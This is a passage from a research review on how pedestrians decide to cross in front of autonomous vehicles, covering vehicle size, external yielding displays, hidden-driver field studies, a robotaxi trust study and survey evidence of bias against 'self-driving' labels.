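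The timing of the question also matters. In the videos of AVs at constant speed, it came so late that almost nobody should have wanted to cross. Average willingness with the light off was 1.89 for the small AV and 1.66 for the bus, close to the lowest possible score of 1, so size had little room to lower it further. In the yielding videos, participants gave their rating after the harder braking was over, not during the first, gentler stage, when they might still have been unsure. Size could have mattered more during that stage, or before the video began, by which point the AV was already less than 4 seconds away.

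The button and the series of shortened videos avoid this problem by measuring people's responses throughout the approach, but both start with the vehicle 50 metres away or less. At 50 km/h, it would arrive in under 4 seconds, which is too soon for some people to consider crossing. If an experiment started with the vehicle 6 seconds away, as some of the Leeds trials did, size would be more likely to affect the decision.

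The drift-diffusion model gives good reason to expect vehicle size to matter most when the vehicle's intent is ambiguous. In this model, a pedestrian who is wary of buses might start further from the decision to cross, or need more evidence before making it. This extra caution delays the decision only slightly when the bus is clearly braking, because the evidence builds up quickly, but it can keep the pedestrian on the kerb when the signs are weak or mixed.

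The results only partially support this idea. Dey and colleagues found the expected pattern, but their two cars also differed in novelty. In Seoul, the difference between large and small AVs was 0.8 seconds with slow yielding, which participants found confusing, 0.2 seconds with fast yielding, and 0.6 seconds when the AV did not yield. None of these differences was tested for significance. In the button experiment, the effect of size in seconds was about as large for yielding vehicles as for the others. The effect of size disappeared in the German videos with the false light, the most contradictory signal, perhaps because participants who believed the light did not find the situation ambiguous.

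Screens probably weaken the effect of size as well. A bus on a laptop is a few centimetres tall, so viewers can judge its braking from the changing picture without feeling small beside it. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited how people perceived the vehicles. Headsets show vehicles at full scale, but participants are still in no danger. The Delft and Munich team also gave its pickup the same engine sound as its Smart, so the sound gave no cue to size.

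An engineer's first priority is to make the vehicle yield clearly, whatever its size. There is no evidence that pedestrians need a different kind of braking from a bus, but they may need to see it slightly sooner. In the button experiment, the pickup reduced the time people felt safe by about 0.17 seconds when it did not yield. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 2.4 metres in that time. A large AV could offset that difference by braking a few metres earlier, though nobody has tested whether this would make people as willing to cross in front of it as in front of a small one.

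## Adding a display that says the car is yielding

A car that brakes early can still leave pedestrians in doubt while it is moving, and many designers want to remove that doubt with an external display. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) gathered 620 publications on the subject up to July 2025, nearly all from 2017 onwards.

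### What a display can show

Most designs use light, typically a band of LEDs around the windscreen or across the bumper that pulses when the car yields. Light bands work in any language and need no new technology, but people have to learn what they mean. Screens with symbols or text are almost as common in the research. They are easier to understand, though symbols do not mean the same thing everywhere and text only helps people who can read it in time. At 40 metres, a letter must be about 6 centimetres tall for someone with normal eyesight to make it out, and much taller to be readable at a glance. A smaller group of designs projects a path or a zebra crossing onto the road. A United Nations lighting regulation restricts these projections to white symbols. Other designs use animated eyes or sound.

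Some displays show only that the car is driving itself, while others show that it is going to stop. A lamp of the first kind stays lit whether the car is yielding or driving on, so pedestrians can't use it to predict what the car will do next. Regulators have nevertheless made the most progress with these status lamps. Singapore requires AVs on trial to show distinctive lighting in automated mode, China has drafted a standard for such lamps, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise ones. Many of the yielding signals in experiments are cyan light bands, which look similar, so a pedestrian who has learned one meaning could easily apply it to the other.

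Displays also differ in whether they describe the car's behaviour, as "Braking" does, or instruct the pedestrian, as "Walk" does. Participants in some studies prefer instructions, but Tran and colleagues report that most reviews recommend describing the car. If several people are waiting, a "Walk" display may instruct someone to cross when it is not safe for them.

### Is movement enough?

Sceptics argue that pedestrians already decide mainly by a vehicle's movement, so a display isn't needed to replace the driver. They add that designers have produced too many incompatible concepts, and that a display competes for people's limited attention and encourages them to rely on it too much. Much of the evidence on ordinary crossing supports the first point. People who cross early go by the size of the gap in traffic, and they can rarely see a driver's eyes at that distance.

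Supporters of displays accept that a car's movement is usually enough to show its intent. However, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) argue in *eHMI for All* that this intent becomes ambiguous just as the car starts to slow down, because it could be yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. On this view, a display is most useful at low speed and short range, when the car is no longer an obvious threat but has not yet stopped. Supporters also say that people want displays, and that a display could make up for pedestrians' mistakes in judging movement, such as failing to notice gentle braking.

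If the sceptics are right, a display should make little difference at any point in the approach, whereas supporters would expect it to matter in the middle, when pedestrians are unsure whether the car will yield, and hardly at all before or after.

In *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians* (2021), Dey, Matviienko and colleagues tested a display alongside different ways of braking. In the gentle version, the car slowed at 2.4 m/s² from 45 metres away. The display did most to convince people when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but still fast enough to make them doubt it would stop. When the display and the movement contradicted each other, people relied on the movement.

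Both camps can therefore cite this result as support. It also suggests that the display can help only briefly. If pedestrians are unsure at speeds of, say, 20 to 30 km/h, a car braking at 2.4 m/s² passes through that range in just over a second, between about 14 and 6 metres from its stopping point. A car that creeps along stays in the range for much longer.

### A creeping car at a crossroads

Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles*, studied a car that crept forward before stopping to yield. They placed 38 people beside a crossroads in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. An AV approached from the right or from the road opposite and stopped at the junction line. In yielding trials, it then edged towards the crossing point for 4 seconds at 1.5 or 3 mph, stopped and waited. In the other trials, it pulled away and drove past. A cyan band around the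 windscreen pulsed in half of the yielding trials, starting when the car edged forward. Half of all trials had a zebra crossing.

People crossed ahead of the AV in 77% of the trials where it yielded and 26% of those where it did not. When it yielded, they set off after an average of 6.1 seconds with a zebra crossing and 8.9 seconds without one. The display made a smaller difference, with averages of 7.2 seconds when it was on and 7.8 seconds when it was off. It shortened the wait only where there was no zebra crossing, and it also led more people there to cross while the car was still edging forward.

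Madigan and colleagues conclude that yielding was the most important source of information, followed by the crossing markings. This ranking is plausible but informal, because they analysed the yielding and non-yielding trials separately and did not compare the effects in a single test. The interviews are consistent with the ranking. Of the 31 people interviewed, 18 said they had used the car's speed to decide, 12 mentioned the zebra crossing and 6 mentioned the display.

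Nobody had explained the display to the participants, and they disagreed about its meaning. Nine thought it meant the car was yielding, 10 took it as an instruction to go, and 10 were completely unsure. Even though so many people failed to understand it, the display saved some time where priority was unclear, which is fairly good evidence for the supporters' view. However, the display came on only when the car was yielding, so people who trusted it could not come to harm.

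### Familiar and unfamiliar signals

A display can also mislead when it is working as designed. If it comes on whenever the car brakes, a pedestrian may think the car is yielding to them when it is stopping for a queue of traffic further on.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) built this situation in virtual reality for *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* Thirty people stood at the kerb of a single-lane road, with two cars waiting at a red light to their left and two more approaching from the right. Once the first approaching car had passed, they could cross in front of the second, which was then 40 metres away, travelling at 30 mph and just starting to brake. In 80% of trials, the second car slowed at 2.43 m/s² and stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian. In the rest, it slowed at 1.52 m/s² to join the queue, so it was still doing about 17 mph when it reached the crossing point.

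The car had either no display, a slowly pulsing cyan band, or flashing headlights. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although this goes against the Highway Code. The researchers did not explain either signal to participants. They excluded from the analysis one participant who had been hit in 17 of the 18 trials where the car did not yield.

Over 40% of crossings came almost as soon as the gap opened, whatever the display. The table shows how many trials ended in a crossing while the car was between 39 and 6 metres away, when it was least clear whether the car would yield. It also shows the number of collisions in the 174 trials per display in which the car did not yield.

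| | No display | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in the unclear range, car yielding | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Crossed in the unclear range, car joining the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Collisions | 2 | 1 | 11 |

People could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart. With no display, they crossed in the unclear range about twice as often when the car was yielding as when it was not. The difference was visible from the start, because the rate of change of tau was about −0.46 for the yielding car and −0.66 for the other. A value of −0.5 separates sufficient from insufficient braking.

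The unfamiliar light band had no detectable effect on these crossings. The headlights increased them for both kinds of car, and caused significantly more collisions than either alternative. In an earlier study by the same group, people had rated the two signals about equally good at conveying "I am giving way", so the ratings were a poor predictor of the signals' effect on behaviour. An easily understood signal makes pedestrians quicker to cross, even when crossing is a mistake.

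### When the display is wrong

The most worrying result comes from a simulator experiment by Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022). After a series of trials in which the display came on and the car yielded, the display came on but the car kept going. Lee and colleagues report that about 30% of participants were hit. This seems to contradict Dey and colleagues, whose participants trusted the car's movement over the display.

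Part of the explanation is that Kaleefathullah and colleagues told people beforehand what the display meant. In the queue experiment, where nobody explained the signals, the light band was involved in only one collision and the familiar headlights in 11. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that explaining a new signal makes it as persuasive as a familiar one. An AV company that wants its display to be useful will have to teach the public what it means.

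How much people rely on the display also depends on their experience with it. By the time the display failed, participants had repeatedly seen the car yield after showing it, so they had good reason to treat it as a reliable early sign. When the display and the car's movement often disagree in an experiment, people have a reason to keep checking the movement.

The third difference is timing. For some of Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants, the display came on one second before the car normally began to brake, and for the others one second after. During the second before braking, pedestrians cannot tell from the car's movement whether it will yield. Even after it brakes, they need a couple of seconds to notice, as in the experiment Sripada describes. A pedestrian who acts on the display in that time steps out before the car's movement could show that the display is wrong.

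The two results are therefore compatible. People check a display against the car's movement when they can see a conflict between the two and have some reason to look for one. A false signal is most likely to mislead them when it appears early and the display has been right before, but a true signal is also most useful under those conditions. The false light in the German videos by Lau, Jipp and Oehl had a similar effect on people who had just learned what it meant.

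A manufacturer could reduce the risk by switching the display on only once the car is braking and its software has committed to stopping, but that would lose some of the time saved. None of these experiments measured how much of the benefit would remain if the display came on only after most people could already see the car braking.

### How trust builds and breaks

Trust is **calibrated** when it matches how the vehicle behaves. Overtrust leads people to step out in front of a car that will not stop, and too little trust keeps them waiting on the kerb after it has stopped. A display that raises trust is therefore an improvement only if people trusted the car too little before.

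The queue experiment shows how trust adjusts with experience. In each block of 30 trials, the car yielded four times before it first slowed for the queue instead. Nine of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights happened the first or second time the car slowed for the queue within the block. After that, people became more careful. When the car yielded with its headlights flashing, they tended to wait longer as the trials went on, until the braking was more obvious. When it was not yielding, they learned to cross as soon as the gap opened or to stay where they were.

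Participants may have been learning how the traffic behaved as much as what the headlights meant. No one who saw the headlights in the last of the three blocks was hit, but by then they had already encountered 12 cars that slowed for the queue with another display or none. There were only 14 collisions in total, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Counting how often the signal was right would not explain this change. Someone who kept count would have expected the car to yield every time after four trials, 80% of the time after the fifth, when the signal first failed, and 83% after the twelfth. Even if accurate, an expectation of 80% is far too low to justify stepping out on the signal alone, because in one trial out of five the car would arrive at about 27 km/h. People seem to have learned to treat the signal as a reason to check the car's braking instead of relying on the signal itself.

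Road users can keep such habits for years. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are often unreliable, with drivers in Britain. The Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how other vehicles moved, while the British drivers relied heavily on the indicators. Pedestrians in a city where AV displays are almost always right may, like the British drivers, have little practice at noticing when a signal is wrong.

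### Several lanes at once

Most of these experiments involved a single lane. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, 45 people in their twenties crossed two lanes of a virtual street, each with a stream of AVs travelling at 14.4 km/h. The AVs either had no display, showed text describing what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or showed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). In some trials, only the cars in one lane yielded.

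| Lanes with displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 s |
| Nearer lane only | 8.9 s (description), 7.6 s (instruction) |
| Farther lane only | 9.5 s (description), 9.1 s (instruction) |
| Both | 13.4 to 15.0 s, depending on the combination |

A display in one lane saved people time, but displays in both lanes slowed them down, presumably because they had to read and reconcile two messages. Perceived mental workload also fell with a display in one lane and rose with displays in both. This is a serious problem for any plan to fit displays to every AV, because the benefit found in single-car experiments could disappear once displays become common.

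The quicker crossings were not necessarily safer. With no displays, people cleared the nearer lane an average of 2.6 seconds before the next vehicle arrived. In every combination that included a display, the average was between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds.

Instructions caused particular trouble when they came from the farther lane. In one set of trials, the cars in that lane yielded while those in the nearer lane kept going. When only the farther cars had displays, "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 participants, compared with 5 for "Braking". Participants counted as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the nearer cars and waiting, and those who did this were also more likely to have a close call in the nearer lane. Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions. The difference in how many people were misled supports the reviewers who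 recommend describing what the car is doing, even if pedestrians say they prefer instructions.

People who trusted AVs or their displays more had more close calls in the nearer lane, while those who said they understood displays better had fewer.

One possible remedy is to show the signal only when it is needed. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, designed a display that switches on according to what the pedestrian and the car each seem likely to do. To judge the pedestrian's intention, the system calculates the acceleration that would bring the person to the point where the two paths cross at the same moment as the car:

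a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here *d* is the pedestrian's distance from that point, *v* is their walking speed and *T* is the car's time to reach it. Suppose the car is 3 seconds away and the pedestrian 3 metres. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s gets −0.27 m/s². They would have to slow down to meet the car, so they are probably going first. Someone standing still gets +0.67 m/s² and is probably waiting. The system makes the same calculation for the car, using boundaries that the researchers fitted to 275 encounters filmed by drone at junctions without traffic lights. If the car and the pedestrian both seem likely to wait, they risk a standoff.

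In a virtual-reality test, people crossed more efficiently and were less distracted with this display than with one that came on at a fixed distance, with no loss of safety. However, pedestrians would have to learn that an unlit display can mean either that the car is about to drive on or that it has detected no need for a signal.

### One display for every road user and vehicle?

A car's display is visible to drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians. Colley and colleagues had 40 people aged 21 to 30 take all three roles in virtual reality, walking freely, steering a car and pedalling a stationary bicycle. The AV had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car yielded. The researchers did not explain the light to participants.

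Across the three roles, the display raised perceived safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. It also reduced mental demand. These effects did not differ significantly between the roles, so Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everyone.

The display's effect on behaviour was less uniform. With it, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, and there was no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road. The set-up may explain the pedestrian result. The first AV to yield did so only after 18 seconds, whereas pedestrians entered the road after 13 to 18 seconds on average, so many had probably crossed in an earlier gap. The cyclists had the right of way and may have slowed to look at the light, since in some conditions they looked at the AVs more when the display was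 present. A signal can evidently make people feel safer without making them enter the road sooner. Because the AV always yielded to the participants, the experiment cannot show whether their extra trust was calibrated.

There is less evidence on vehicles of different sizes. In Lau, Jipp and Oehl's videos, the same pulsing light was about equally persuasive on a small car and a city bus, whether the signal was true or false. The same light band design therefore seems to work on both, at least for people who already know what it means. However, a bus needs at least as much protection against false signals as a car, given the harm it can do.

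Putting a display on a larger vehicle raises practical questions that can't be settled with a video of a bus approaching from the front. A band under a bus windscreen may sit at a different height from one on a car, and someone standing beside a long lorry may not see its front. Of the 620 publications Tran and colleagues collected, only 28 covered goods vehicles, including delivery robots, compared with 407 on passenger cars. Sixteen studied vehicle type or size as a factor.

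### Is the field converging?

Tran and colleagues examined whether a decade of this research was converging on any conclusions. They found agreement on the basic principle that displays should use simple visual cues to make clear what the car will do, but none on whether cars need displays at all or which kind works best. They could not combine the results in a meta-analysis because different studies used the same names for different measures.

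Researchers and carmakers have proposed a wide range of designs, including smiling grilles, animated eyes and projected crossings, but companies have deployed only a few simple lights and sounds, and regulations cover little beyond lamps and their colours. Tran and colleagues regard this filtering as healthy and compare it with the history of turn signals, which began as optional additions to hand signals before regulators standardised their colour and position.

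The comparison is encouraging, but yielding is harder to signal safely than turning. A turn signal announces a manoeuvre to everyone, whereas a yielding signal is useful only to the people the car is yielding to, and dangerous to anyone else who acts on it. Research has concentrated on whether displays work when their signals are correct. Only 14 of the 620 publications looked at malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust, and only 13 looked at the effects of growing familiarity with displays. We would learn much more from trials in which people meet many AVs over weeks and the displays are occasionally wrong than from more studies of a single car with a new light pattern, which will not settle the argument between sceptics and supporters.

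Robotaxi companies have mostly used simple signals. As of 2025, Tran and colleagues found no widely deployed displays on Baidu Apollo or Pony.ai cars, which relied mainly on movement. Zoox used coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Waymo has gone further with a rooftop LED dome, introduced in 2020 to help passengers find their car. By 2023, the dome could also show icons warning that someone was crossing the road or getting in or out, and alert cyclists that a door was about to open. None of the robotaxis that Tran and colleagues describe has the pulsing windscreen band from the Leeds experiments, so pedestrians still have to judge whether one will stop mainly from its movement.

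## Staged encounters with real vehicles

Participants in a simulator know that the car cannot hurt them. To include the mass, noise and danger of a real vehicle, researchers stage encounters on campuses, in car parks and on quiet roads. Few have had access to an autonomous car, so most have run a **hidden-driver study**, in which a concealed person drives a car presented as driverless. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, or "ghost driver" when a costume hides the person.

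### How to hide a driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) at Stanford University disguised a car's driver as a seat. The costume was a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover. The driver looked out through black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. A roof-mounted laser scanner and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" helped make the car look driverless.

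Other teams put someone who was not driving in plain view. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, a Swedish study, used a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left. The person behind the dummy wheel read a newspaper while the real driver sat on the other side. In Delft, Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017) had the front passenger drive with a joystick for *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*.

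The main advantage of staged encounters is that people can meet the car while going about their day. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a student hurrying to lunch has reasons to cross that a volunteer in a headset lacks. People also cross in groups, look at their phones and misunderstand each other. The vehicle has its real size, weight and sound, although the Stanford and Nottingham cars were quiet because they were electric.

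The main limitation of staged encounters is that researchers keep speeds low for safety, so real-world studies cover a narrow range of vehicle behaviour, as *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) notes. The Swedish car approached at about 12 km/h, started braking 10 metres from the corner where pedestrians appeared, and stopped 3 metres from it, which takes a deceleration of only 0.8 m/s². The simulated car in Leeds reached 55 km/h and braked at up to 5.72 m/s², which would be hard to justify in front of a volunteer on a real road.

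A hidden driver also can't repeat the same braking exactly. At Stanford, a coordinator radioed the driver whenever someone approached, and the team struggled to make the car and pedestrian arrive together. In Nottingham, the driver gave way to everyone, and may have braked harder for people who arrived late. Large and colleagues did not record the car's speed or deceleration. Studies like these can show whether people cross in front of the car, but not which kind of braking led them to cross.

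Most people in these studies believed the car was driving itself, though fewer than the researchers suggest. At Stanford, 26 of 30 people interviewed thought so. In Nottingham, Large and colleagues count 53 of 64 survey respondents as not believing that someone was driving, but 20 of those 53 had answered "not sure", so only about half of all respondents believed the car was driving itself. One group of students had spotted the driver's arms.

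### Do people cross differently when they see no driver?

The Stanford team filmed 67 people. Of these, 49 were at a car park exit that crosses a pavement, and 18, mainly cyclists, were at a traffic circle. Only two people clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly restarted just as people were about to cross. Other pedestrians slowed or stopped when the car restarted. The car's erratic movement seems to have bothered people more than the apparently empty driver's seat did.

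Later studies of this kind had similar results. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore, Currano and colleagues drove a ghost-driver car with no display in everyday traffic, and everyone crossed in front of it. According to a companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), people hesitated little and most paid little attention to the car's driverless appearance. In Nottingham, where the car sometimes carried a display, cameras recorded 520 pedestrians. Only four crossed behind the car, and more than 80% kept their pace. About one in eight gestured at it, mostly in thanks, so some may have assumed it had a driver.

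None of these three studies included the same car with a visible driver for comparison, so the finding that people crossed "normally" rests on the researchers' judgement. The results rule out widespread refusal to cross, but not a half-second hesitation. Data from people who never noticed the empty seat also can't establish how an empty seat affects crossing.

On a closed road, Rodríguez Palmeiro compared how 24 people responded to a conventional car and to several versions of an apparently automated one, with a newspaper-reading "driver" or with signs on the roof, bonnet and sides. Participants indicated whether they would cross but did not cross. Neither their critical gap, the shortest gap they would accept, nor their stress differed significantly between the versions. Yet most had noticed the differences and said that these had influenced them. With 24 people who each see every version,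 a test can reliably detect only average differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

The Swedish team also tested 24 people, who crossed a lane in a parking garage to reach a ticket machine. They rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5 after each encounter. The table gives the median ratings:

| Car | Driver making eye contact | "Driver" reading a newspaper | Newspaper and display |
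|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching and braking | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Standing still | 5 | 4 | 5 |

People felt significantly less safe with the newspaper reader unless a light strip on the windscreen, which the team had explained beforehand, signalled that the car was about to yield. The paper does not report whether they also crossed later. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of automation, because a person who appears to be ignoring the road may be more alarming than an empty seat. In an earlier test at a zebra crossing, one of nine participants would have crossed before the car stopped when there was no strip, and three of nine when there was one, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

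Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) staged encounters between about 50 people and a van presented as self-driving, with a screen on its front. People relied mainly on the van's distance, not the screen. The experiment was designed to test displays, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a missing driver.

People can feel uneasy about a car with no attentive driver, but these studies provide no good evidence that they cross differently in front of it. The videos by Dey and colleagues produced the same result, and the two cars in them were much more closely matched.

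### Movement gestures

The Stanford car caused the most trouble when it moved forward again after stopping. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces*, help to explain why. They watched drivers and pedestrians at city intersections and found that drivers sometimes use movement as a gesture, meaning they move the car specifically to communicate. Drivers give up the space in front of the car by stopping well short of the line and claim it by creeping forward.

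The meaning of a car's movement depends on the road layout, surrounding activity and local custom. A driver who creeps forward at a blind corner may only want a better view. Stopping short of the line is less ambiguous, partly because the car must brake harder. A car travelling at 30 km/h that starts braking 20 metres from the line needs to decelerate at about 1.7 m/s² to stop at the line, but 2.3 m/s² to stop 5 metres before it.

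The Stanford driver deliberately started moving again after stopping, to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection. To the people in front of it, the car had yielded and then stopped yielding. One participant described waiting, starting to cross, seeing the car start as well, and stopping again. An AV that rolls forward slightly while its software recalculates could have the same effect, even if there is no danger of it hitting anyone.

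### A real autonomous car, braking early or late

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided inconsistent braking by using a car that really drove itself. Thirty-two people with an average age of 40 crossed in front of it at a zebra crossing on a single-lane road at the University of Alcalá in Spain, and also rode in it as passengers. A backup driver sat at the wheel, hidden by the sun visor according to the preliminary paper of the same title (2023). Participants knew about the backup driver and had been told the driver would intervene only in an emergency.

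In the first trial, the car drove over the crossing without stopping, so that participants would believe it might do so again. It stopped in all of the other four trials, which came in random order. Each time it approached at 30 km/h and braked at a constant rate:

- **Gentle braking** began 40 metres from the stopping point, at about 0.87 m/s².
- **Aggressive braking** began 20 metres away, at about 1.74 m/s².

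Izquierdo and colleagues describe even the "aggressive" braking as extremely conservative, and some of the early-braking cars in Leeds slowed harder. As in most simulator studies, the car braked harder when it braked later.

In half the trials, an LED strip on the bumper was red while the car cruised, then turned green when the car began to brake. Participants knew that green meant the car had detected something and was responding, but not that it would stop.

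Each pedestrian started with their back to the road, turned round at a signal and walked to the crossing. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would yield. The car's sensors and cameras recorded its distance and speed when the pedestrian entered its lane. In one example, the car was 8 metres away and still doing 17 km/h.

| Braking | Display | Average confidence | Ratings of 6 or 7 |
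|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.25 | 15 of 32 |
| Aggressive | Off | 4.69 | 10 of 32 |
| Gentle | On | 6.16 | 26 of 32 |
| Aggressive | On | 5.31 | 17 of 32 |

The display raised confidence significantly with both kinds of braking. Gentle braking raised it significantly only when the display was on.

People's crossing behaviour did not always match their confidence. With the display off, they entered the lane when the car was significantly further away if it braked gently than if it braked aggressively, even though their confidence had not differed significantly. Turning the display on led people to step out at a greater distance when the car braked gently. When it braked aggressively, the display made them more confident but did not detectably change when they crossed.

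The first disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Izquierdo and colleagues treat a greater distance as an earlier decision, but as in Leeds, it is not necessarily one. If a pedestrian steps out when the aggressively braking car is 8 metres from its stopping point, about 4.2 seconds have passed since the car reached the 40-metre mark. After the same time, the gently braking car would still be 13 metres away. Someone who steps out when the gently braking car is 10 metres away has therefore crossed later. The greater distance still shows a larger safety margin.

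The second disagreement is harder to explain, because both trials used the same braking. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceive from the car's movement outweighs the information from the display. That is plausible and fits the simulator results, but the display's timing also differed. It turned green when braking began, so in the aggressive trials it stayed red, the colour for "stop", until the car was 20 metres away. Pedestrians then saw the green light for half as long before the car stopped. A display that turned green at 40 metres in both cases would have separated the two explanations, but in the aggressive trials it would have signalled that the car was yielding before it began to brake.

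The questionnaires were also biased towards crediting the display, because people filled them in after the car had safely stopped. One question asked how the display had affected their confidence, and it is easier to say afterwards that it helped than to step in front of a moving car because of it.

After the session, 24 of the 32 participants felt more confident about meeting an AV as a pedestrian, seven felt the same and one felt less confident. The car had stopped for them in every trial after the first.

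### Twenty minutes with a robotaxi

A field study in Guangzhou in 2025 came closer to ordinary traffic. Chang, Yi and colleagues recruited 33 people, all but two of them under 35, for *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*. Participants spent 20 minutes crossing a two-way road as many times as they could at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, judging for themselves when it was safe. Commercial robotaxis operate in the area, and Pony.ai supplied another that drove past repeatedly, with a safety driver in the front who never intervened. Participants filled in a questionnaire about trust in AVs before and after the crossings.

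Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly, but in their model the difference between before and after is not significant by itself (*p* = 0.2). The change depended significantly (*p* = 0.01) on each person's "interaction" score, which covers matters such as how safe they would feel crossing in front of an AV. Each extra point on this seven-point scale went with 0.69 more points of trust before the crossings and 0.82 more afterwards, so people who scored three points higher than others gained about 0.4 points more trust.

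Average trust probably rose, but it is unclear by how much. The *p*-value of 0.2 does not show that average trust stayed the same. In a model like this, unless the researchers centred the scores, it refers to someone with an interaction score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of one. The paper does not report the average trust scores needed to settle the question, and one printed coefficient is inconsistent with its test statistic.

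The order of the questionnaires is also a problem, because participants gave their interaction scores after the crossings, along with their second trust rating. A good experience could have raised both, so the result does not show that initially receptive participants gained more trust.

People who reported more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted AVs more. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the cars always responded safely, which rewarded careless crossing. But the model links mistakes to trust in general, not to the change in trust, so the cars' responses during those 20 minutes can't explain it. Even so, the people most likely to step out without looking may also be the most prone to overtrust AVs.

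The study did not manipulate braking, and no participant met a car that failed to yield. It shows how trust may develop around a reliable robotaxi, but it did not test whether people would notice if a robotaxi were unreliable.

### No test of vehicle size

None of these staged studies varied vehicle size. The ghost-driver, newspaper-reader and Alcalá experiments each used one car or the same car with different signs and lights. Buses and trucks passed the crossing in Guangzhou, but Chang and colleagues did not compare responses to them. It is therefore still unknown whether pedestrians wait longer for a real bus than for a real car that brakes in exactly the same way. This is also the question that screen-based studies are least suited to answer.

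The equipment to test the effect of vehicle size in staged encounters already exists. The Alcalá car began braking at a set distance from the crossing, and a bus could run the same program. Recruiting enough participants would be harder. If the effect of size is as small as the simulator and video studies suggest, say 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 200 people who each met both vehicles. The experiments in this section that controlled which version of the car each person met had at most about 50 participants.

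### How far simulator results carry over

Few researchers have compared virtual and real crossings directly. Martín Serrano and colleagues (2024) had 18 people cross in front of an AV at a real crosswalk and at a virtual copy of it, and found that they were more cautious at the virtual one. This contradicts the evidence cited by Tran and colleagues that people take more risks in VR. Both findings could be true, since a headset removes the danger but also makes it harder to judge distance and walk naturally. Which effect is stronger may depend on the equipment and the task.

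*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) makes a looser comparison. It recorded 328 virtual crossing attempts and describes its results as consistent with observations on a real road, where most people crossed in front of a seemingly driverless car even after it had behaved badly towards them. The people and cars differed between the two settings, so the results agree only on the general pattern.

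The same is true of braking. In both Leeds and Alcalá, people stepped out while the car was farther away if it braked early and gently, and the car's movement affected them more than a light did. It is reasonable to trust simulators on the direction of such effects at low speed, but their exact gaps and waiting times are much less reliable. No staged study has checked the simulator results for cars that approach at 50 km/h or brake hard, where a wrong estimate would be most dangerous.

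## What pedestrians say in surveys and interviews

Surveys reach far more people than staged encounters do, and researchers can use them to ask about situations too dangerous to stage with volunteers, such as a lorry approaching on a wet hill. But researchers learn only what people think they would do, or how they judge someone else's crossing.

### The effect of the words "self-driving"

Because a hidden driver's braking varies, a staged comparison of cars with and without a visible driver may also compare two styles of driving. *Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) varied only what participants were told about who was driving. The researchers showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short clips of real pedestrians meeting dark saloon cars at Vancouver crosswalks without signals. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers told each participant that four of them,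 chosen at random, were self-driving. About half the viewers of each clip therefore believed that a computer was driving, although everyone saw the car move in the same way.

Participants rated the yielding, the pedestrian's comfort and the pedestrian's safety on scales from −10 to 10. The clips also differed in passing time, the safety margin between the pedestrian and the car. This let Gill and colleagues convert the effect of the label into seconds, by dividing it by the effect of one extra second of passing time:

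| Rating | Effect of "self-driving" label | Effect of one extra second | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −0.45 | +1.12 | 0.40 s |
| Adequate yielding | −0.35 | +1.40 | 0.25 s |
| Safety | −0.20 | +1.75 | 0.11 s |

All three effects are statistically significant but small. In earlier research at the same crosswalks, the team found that cars had to leave pedestrians 1.2 seconds more than bicycles did for them to seem equally comfortable, which is three times the effect of the label. A hidden-driver study with two dozen people could easily miss a bias as small as the label's.

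The label may also have influenced what people thought they saw. When the researchers revealed the deception, 102 participants said they had not believed the labels, but 60 of them had earlier reported differences in how the "self-driving" and regular cars behaved.

People vary widely around the average. Gill and colleagues class 41% of the population as sceptics, with a bias against self-driving cars equivalent to at least one second, 34% as optimists, with an equally large bias in favour of the cars, and 25% as neutral. They calculate that self-driving cars would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than other cars for 85% of people to find them equally comfortable.

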